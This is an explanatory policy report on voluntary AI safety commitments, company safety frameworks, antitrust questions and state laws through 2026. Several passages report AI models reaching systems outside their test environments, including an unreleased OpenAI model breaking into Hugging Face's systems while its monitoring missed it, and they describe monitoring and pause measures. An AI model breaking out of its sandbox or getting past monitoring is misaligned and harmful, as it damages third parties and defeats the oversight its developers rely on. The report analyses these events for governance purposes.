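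Critics replied that the White House had appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues regard this as the main design flaw, because the companies made their promises in public but there was no system for monitoring what they did next or reporting it to the public. A company could sign and change nothing, or carry out only the convenient parts, and voters and customers might still believe that it was taking serious action. The administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but officials could not do this usefully without knowing what each company had failed to do.

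The journalist Melissa Heikkilä made an early check of this kind for *MIT Technology Review*. She wrote to the seven July signatories a year after they had signed, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that the companies had taken steps on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports of faults, and publishing their own reports. She relied largely on what the companies chose to tell her.

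### A deception case at the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the general law against deceptive business practices, offers one indirect way to enforce the commitments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a broken public promise as a possible deception. Under its 1983 policy, the agency has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or how they used it.

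In the best-known example, the FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its promises about users' privacy, and Facebook settled by accepting an order to change its practices. The agency later accused the company of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order first and seeks heavy penalties if the company disobeys.

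A case over the White House commitments would probably take the same course. If a signatory told its customers that independent experts had tested a new model when none had, the FTC could demand the company's internal records, which no journalist or academic can do, and compare them with the claim. A case about the promise to "commit generally" to advancing privacy would be much harder to win, because almost any activity would satisfy the promise. Materiality could also be a problem. A claim of outside testing might influence someone choosing a chatbot for a school, but few customers will have thought about which employees can copy the model's weights.

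The FTC does not appear to have brought such a case against any company over the 2023 commitments. It has pursued AI companies for deception, but over their advertising. In September 2024, it announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the work matched a human lawyer's. Strict enforcement could also weaken voluntary schemes, because lawyers may advise companies to stay out or to sign only vague texts so that they have no clear promise to break.

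### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check of the commitments in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own documents, made public by 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, whether they helped or harmed the company.

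Their treatment of the seventh commitment illustrates the method. Its text has companies "commit generally" to supporting several aims, and Wang and colleagues turned these into four questions:

- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

Each question then needed a test that two people could apply the same way. To pass the first, a company had to identify a trust and safety team by name, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and allowed their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The question about children was easier. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step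 without subtracting points for conduct that worked against it, so Meta passed because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its messaging services prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team settled the remaining cases in discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, and differences in how fully companies document their work added to it. If two careful readers of the same documents often disagree about whether a company kept a promise, the company and the public are unlikely to agree either.

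The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both had 67%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of 30, but it had signed about a year after most of the others and so had the least time to act. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps promote them, but none had met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

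Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme to detect insider threats. The zeros do not prove that the eleven companies left their models unprotected. A company may not describe its defences to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories develop few models or none. Still, at least one company met each indicator, so it must be possible to disclose something without compromising security.

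The promise to reward outsiders who report faults had the second-lowest average score, 34%, and eight companies scored zero. These scores are harder to excuse. A bounty works only if people know about it, so a company has no reason to keep one secret, and missing evidence here probably does mean that the company had done little.

Sharing information with governments was also rare. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium the institute had set up, and each got a point for joining a forum. Wang and colleagues did not count membership as sharing, because they found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium.

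The highest average, 92% for marking AI-made sound and images, is misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce such content, and they received all four points because the commitment did not apply to them. Those four points equal Apple's total score. The other eight companies averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The overall percentages also depend on how many indicators each commitment had. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and the security of model weights for three, so a company could disclose nothing about how it protects its weights and still score 90%.

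Wang and colleagues found that the July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. The two comparisons are almost the same, because the Forum's six members were all the July signatories except Inflection, which scored 37%. One company is limited evidence, but Inflection's score suggests that signing early does not explain the higher scores. The White House had written the commitments with the largest model developers in mind, and those firms also had the most staff to test models and publish reports.

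The researchers gave a company zero when it kept a promise without publishing any evidence, but the companies had not promised to publish any apart from the reports under the sixth commitment. An average of 53% therefore means that outsiders could confirm about half of the individual points from what the companies had published, not that the companies broke about half of their promises. Supporters of legislation can fairly reply that a regulator with the power to demand records would not face this problem.

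The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before July 2023, as the Alignment Research Center's work on GPT-4 and Claude shows. To measure the effect of the commitments, a researcher would need to know what each company did beforehand, or compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months what they have done under each commitment, and especially what they would not have done otherwise.

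### The accord of September 2026

President Trump also used a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It concerns the control of frontier models. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI. Musk's company, now part of SpaceX, had not signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had, but they were not among the six companies in 2026.

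The text fills a single page and has its own title, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
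2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The reference to unintended access followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. If that happened again, the company's monitoring should detect it. The internal team and the auditor would each check whether the monitoring had worked, and if it had not, the directors would have to ensure that the company fixed it.

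The accord's use of "should" makes the four layers sound like advice. The signatories ended more firmly, writing that they considered the controls critical whether or not the law required them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". An FTC lawyer would probably start from that sentence. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that fails to act and does not require companies to publish what their auditors find.

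Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. As with the commitments of 2023, it is therefore hard to tell what the accord changes, because a company that hires an auditor in December might have done so anyway.

Opinions of the accord followed the positions of 2023 fairly closely. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI open. Alex Pascal of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between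 developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents.

The signatories and the president's advisers disagreed on how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill on government testing.

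### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord set no dates. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its other members in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The Force met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed on a timetable with them. Stan (2026) sets it out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

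Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment about the board is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

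The timetable makes it easier to see whether a company has started, but as Stan notes, the promises remain voluntary and there is no date by which auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor in December and receive the first assessment a year later. The order is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls they will examine. That could work well if the auditors help expose weak standards early, but the timetable doesn't assign them that task.

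### Faults repaired and repeated

The two agreements differ most in who checks the companies and what the public learns.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, in three rounds | 6 |
| Models | Mainly models stronger than those already released | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Subjects | Weapons, hacking, theft of weights, bias, privacy, marking of AI content and others | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems |
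| Checks on the company | None arranged | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Public information | A report on each significant new model | A roadmap for technical controls |
| Dates | To begin at once, with no later deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord partly repairs the worst fault of the 2023 commitments, because people other than the managers who built and sold a model would examine how the company controls it. An external auditor could see records that Wang and colleagues could not, and a company that protects its weights well could prove it without publishing the details. The accord also covers models before release. In 2023 the companies mostly promised to test models for public release and to guard the weights of unreleased ones, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

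These checks are not fully independent. The company chooses its auditor and presumably pays it. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes that elect the directors, so members of a board committee there would depend on his support for their seats. The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Auditors of company accounts avoid much of this problem because they compare the accounts with standards that the company did not write. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which may eventually provide something similar, but they would still be writing their own rules.

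Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and suit each company's business. The accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, since there are fewer companies and most of them train frontier models, although Nvidia, whose main business is chips, made the same promises as OpenAI. The wording is hardly more precise than in 2023. The companies promised "robust" controls but did not agree on how dangerous a model may be before they stop training it or refuse to release it. Two signatories could follow all four layers and make opposite decisions about the same model, as two developers could under NIST's framework.

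The accord also differs from the 2023 commitments in its relation to legislation. Biden's White House presented the commitments as a stopgap until binding rules were ready, so a company that ignored them might expect a stricter law. The signatories of 2026 wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit the technology's development. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the agreement to mean that the United States would stay with self-regulation. The threat of a federal law was already weak in 2023, as the fate of the Blumenthal-Hawley plan shows, and companies had even less reason to fear one under Trump.

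The accord commits companies to less public disclosure than the 2023 commitments did. Wang and colleagues had asked for commitments that the public can verify, and the companies had at least promised in 2023 to publish a report on each significant new model. Under the accord's timetable, only the roadmap for technical controls has to be announced. Researchers who repeat the 2025 study for the accord may be able to establish that a company has hired an auditor, but they will learn the auditor's findings only if the company publishes them. Five of the six signatories can still be held to their 2023 promise to report on new models, but the sixth, xAI, never made that promise.

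## Companies' own safety frameworks and the state laws built on them

Neither White House agreement specified how dangerous a model could become before its developer had to stop. Some companies set such limits for themselves in safety frameworks, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches particular capabilities. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to halt development or hold back a release if those safeguards were not ready. This was the most demanding form of self-regulation available that year.

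### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first such framework on 19 September 2023, following a suggestion from the Alignment Research Center. To explain the need for it, Anthropic imagined a car industry in which any new model might suddenly acquire a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A manufacturer would have to keep checking its cars and know in advance how to respond.

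The policy dealt only with catastrophes that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

A chess program would be at ASL-1 and need no special precautions. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Such a model might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful. A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or by succeeding at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

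Anthropic would class a model as ASL-3 if further work could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the original training cost. This applied even if the model refused dangerous requests, because someone who stole it could probably remove the refusals for that price.

Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in its "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level could therefore reach at most about two thirds of the dangerous level before the next test.

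Before training an ASL-3 model further, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and even a state could not steal them cheaply. It could release the model only if leading experts, after dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous subject, could not get it to help cause a catastrophe.

If a test gave a warning and the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. Its next step depended on what it found:

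- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one, update the policy and resume training.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its executives would consider deleting them.
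- If a model already on sale proved more capable than earlier tests had indicated, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for an emergency.

Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government, describes the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

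Anthropic's board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to hold it to its public mission. The company had to publish any change before it took effect. It expected to loosen the limits substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. No outsider had to approve a test result, a release or a new version of the policy.

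### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would score each model from low to critical in every category, both with and without safeguards. The score with safeguards would determine what the company could do next.

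| Score with safeguards | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help only with side tasks, such as translation | Release it |
| Medium | Save skilled attackers much of their time, for example half | Release it |
| High | Find and exploit valuable flaws in well-protected systems without human help | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Do the same for flaws of every severity in all software, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Work only on making it safer |

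A very capable model could therefore still go on sale if its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI noted that releasing a model only to trusted customers might count as a safeguard.

A preparedness team would run the tests and report every month to an advisory group of staff from across the company. The group would make recommendations, but the chief executive or a deputy would decide, and could do so without waiting for the group. Only the board could reverse the decision. The person under most pressure to launch a product would therefore judge whether it was too dangerous. The board's power to overrule him looked weak at the time. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman a month earlier, but he returned within days after a staff revolt, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

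### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum funds safety research, collects good practice and lets members share information about threats and faults in their models. It has helped companies write safety frameworks that use similar terms, but it cannot punish a member for ignoring its own.

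The promise to stop became much more common in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea, and four more companies joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own limit.

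*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that twelve companies had adopted a safety framework by early 2026. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore still had none a year after the deadline, and the text they had signed provided no way to enforce the commitment.

### Frameworks as groundwork for law

The main defence of these frameworks is that companies can find out which rules are workable before a legislature writes them. Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones and later inform legislation. Anthropic (2026) reported that much of this had happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU then began to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

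The policy also changed Anthropic's products. To meet the ASL-3 standard for release, the company built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Nobody outside the company required this, so it is good evidence that a voluntary framework can lead to real safety work.

Critics object that the same firm sets the limit, judges whether a model has reached it, and may move it. Anthropic's review of its first year under its framework partly supports this objection. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. In the new version of October 2024, Anthropic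 extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin because, it said, the science of testing was too immature to support one. It also stopped treating its original measure of self-copying as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

Anthropic reported the lapses itself, and outsiders probably would not have discovered them otherwise. But in each case the company decided whether to change its conduct or its rule. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a biological attacker would be more likely to trick a released model than to steal one. That may well be right, but the company put the standard into effect the same month, so it had eased a requirement just before it had to meet it.

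### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The company had promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It now divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever its rivals did and those it recommended to the whole industry. It moved protection against powerful states stealing model weights to the second group. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

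Anthropic's chief reason for giving up the promise was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen".

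Inconclusive test results were another reason. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could hardly persuade them while it was unsure whether its model had crossed one.

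Anthropic added that the federal government had prioritised economic growth and competition with other countries, and that some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any single company. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report another reason: the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so might force it to pause.

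Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the leading competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, as any company is.

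In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if they add significant risks. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it concerns a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review.

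Reactions were mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more favourable. They point out that the promise had never been absolute, since a footnote in the 2024 policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the risk reports. They also warn that other companies may use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework".

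The old footnote is a weaker defence than it seems. Anthropic let people believe that the promise was binding, as Williams and Freund acknowledge, and gained trust from that belief. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for when rivals are careless. Its argument about competition is serious, but any developer could use it to drop almost any burdensome safeguard. The argument therefore also supports rules that bind every developer. Anthropic accepts this, writing in its policy that outside bodies governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. Williams and Freund conclude that the company should campaign harder for such rules.

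### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four levels to two, high and critical, and moved persuasion to other company policies. It also provided that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this clause. Under these conditions OpenAI cannot simply copy a careless rival, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

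On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development as its framework required. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

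OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures that followed. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also introduced new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

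This is the best evidence so far that a developer will accept a delay for safety without being legally required to. OpenAI gave up training time and computing power while its rivals were still advancing. But it acted after both the break-in and the warning about Astra, so the framework may not have been the only reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the monitoring had not covered the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that ties safeguards to a model's capability gives little protection when the developer underestimates that capability.

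On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework allowed it if the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI's leadership judged that they did.

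OpenAI had meanwhile begun to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to models reaching the highest thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. Revising rules written before such models existed may be justified, but outsiders had no say in the timing. There was also a dispute over who would apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

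Some of the changes since then point towards stricter rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a distant goal.

### Why a careful company can lose ground

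An example shows how the competition argument works. Two firms have each built a new model and can either test it fully or release it early. The table gives one firm's profit in arbitrary units, and the other firm faces the same choice.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests fully** | 3 | 1 |
| **Firm releases early** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival tests, the firm earns 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing. If the rival releases early, the firm earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing. Early release earns more in both cases, so both firms choose it and earn 2 each. They would have earned 3 each if both had tested.

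If a regulator detects an early release with probability *p* and imposes a fine of *F*, the expected fine is *p* × *F*. Testing becomes more profitable than early release once this exceeds 1. If the regulator catches one early release in four, the fine has to be greater than 4, and 4 is the most the firm can earn.

Reputation can have the same effect without a regulator. If customers reward a firm that tests with extra business worth *R*, testing pays better when *R* is greater than 1. Reputation and fines can also work together, in which case testing pays better when *R* + *p* × *F* exceeds 1. With a reputational gain of half a unit and the same chance of detection, a fine of just over 2 would be enough. But customers can only reward testing that they can recognise, and outsiders could confirm only about half of what the White House signatories promised in 2023.

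The result depends on the payoffs. If two early releases led to accidents that frightened customers away, each firm might earn only half a unit, and a firm whose rival released early would then do better to test. The example also assumes that the firms choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, each can threaten to release early in every later round if the other does so once. A firm that releases early then gains one unit now and loses one in every later round, so testing is at least as profitable if the firm values the next round's profit at least half as much as the present one's. A developer that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may value later profits less than that.

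The table also leaves out everyone but the two firms, including people who would be harmed by a dangerous release or helped by an early new medicine. It therefore shows why firms might test less than they would jointly prefer, but a legislature cannot use it to determine how much testing is best for the public.

Anthropic tries to change the game by promising to match competitors that can show their models are safe. If a firm is certain to copy its rival, the rival gets 3 by testing and 2 by releasing early, so it will test. This works only if the rival believes the promise, because once it has tested, the first firm could earn 4 by breaking its word. Each firm must also know what the other is doing, and Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether its conditions applied.

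A penalty that applies to only one firm leaves that firm worse off, because it will test and earn 1 while its rival releases early and earns 4.

### Antitrust law and joint restraint

The firms could also solve the problem by agreeing that both will test, but in the United States such an agreement is legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products looks much like a cartel that limits output. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

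Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court replied that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. An agreement on a particular safety test would be much easier to defend than an agreement not to train models above a certain size, because the test might improve the products without stopping anyone from selling them.

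Companies have more freedom when they act separately. Each may adopt a framework, copy a rival's safeguards or pause on its own. They may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict them all, because the courts protect joint petitions to government. So American developers can jointly ask Congress to impose a pause that they might not be allowed to agree on among themselves.

This became a practical question in September 2026. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

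The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies that say or do similar things have not broken the law if each decided for itself, so public statements alone are weak evidence. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because it is expensive to defend and lawyers may advise executives to stop discussing safety with competitors.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could show companies which discussions the government considers harmless, but customers could still sue. Informal official approval does not necessarily protect a company either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected that defence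 from oil companies that had propped up prices with federal officials' knowledge. A statute requiring every developer to test would remove most of the difficulty, because companies would not need an agreement with one another.

### California and New York

State legislators used the companies' safety frameworks as a model and made parts of them compulsory. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on essential infrastructure.

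OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't take into account whether models were used in high-risk settings, and feared it would give the public a false sense of security.

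Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also forbade releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

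| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Framework | Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Write, publish and follow a safety framework |
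| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

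Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it will apply, and how it protects unreleased weights. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model at release and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may raise the chance of detection, a major factor in the two-firm example.

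Under California's SB 53, a company that ignores its published framework now risks a fine, whereas in 2023 it risked only its reputation. But the developer, not the state, still decides how dangerous a model may be. It writes its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, since the company published the change and explained it at length.

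Companies can also separate their legal duties from their other promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to California's law and the EU code. OpenAI wrote that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. States will find it harder to enforce a promise that a company leaves out of its compliance document.

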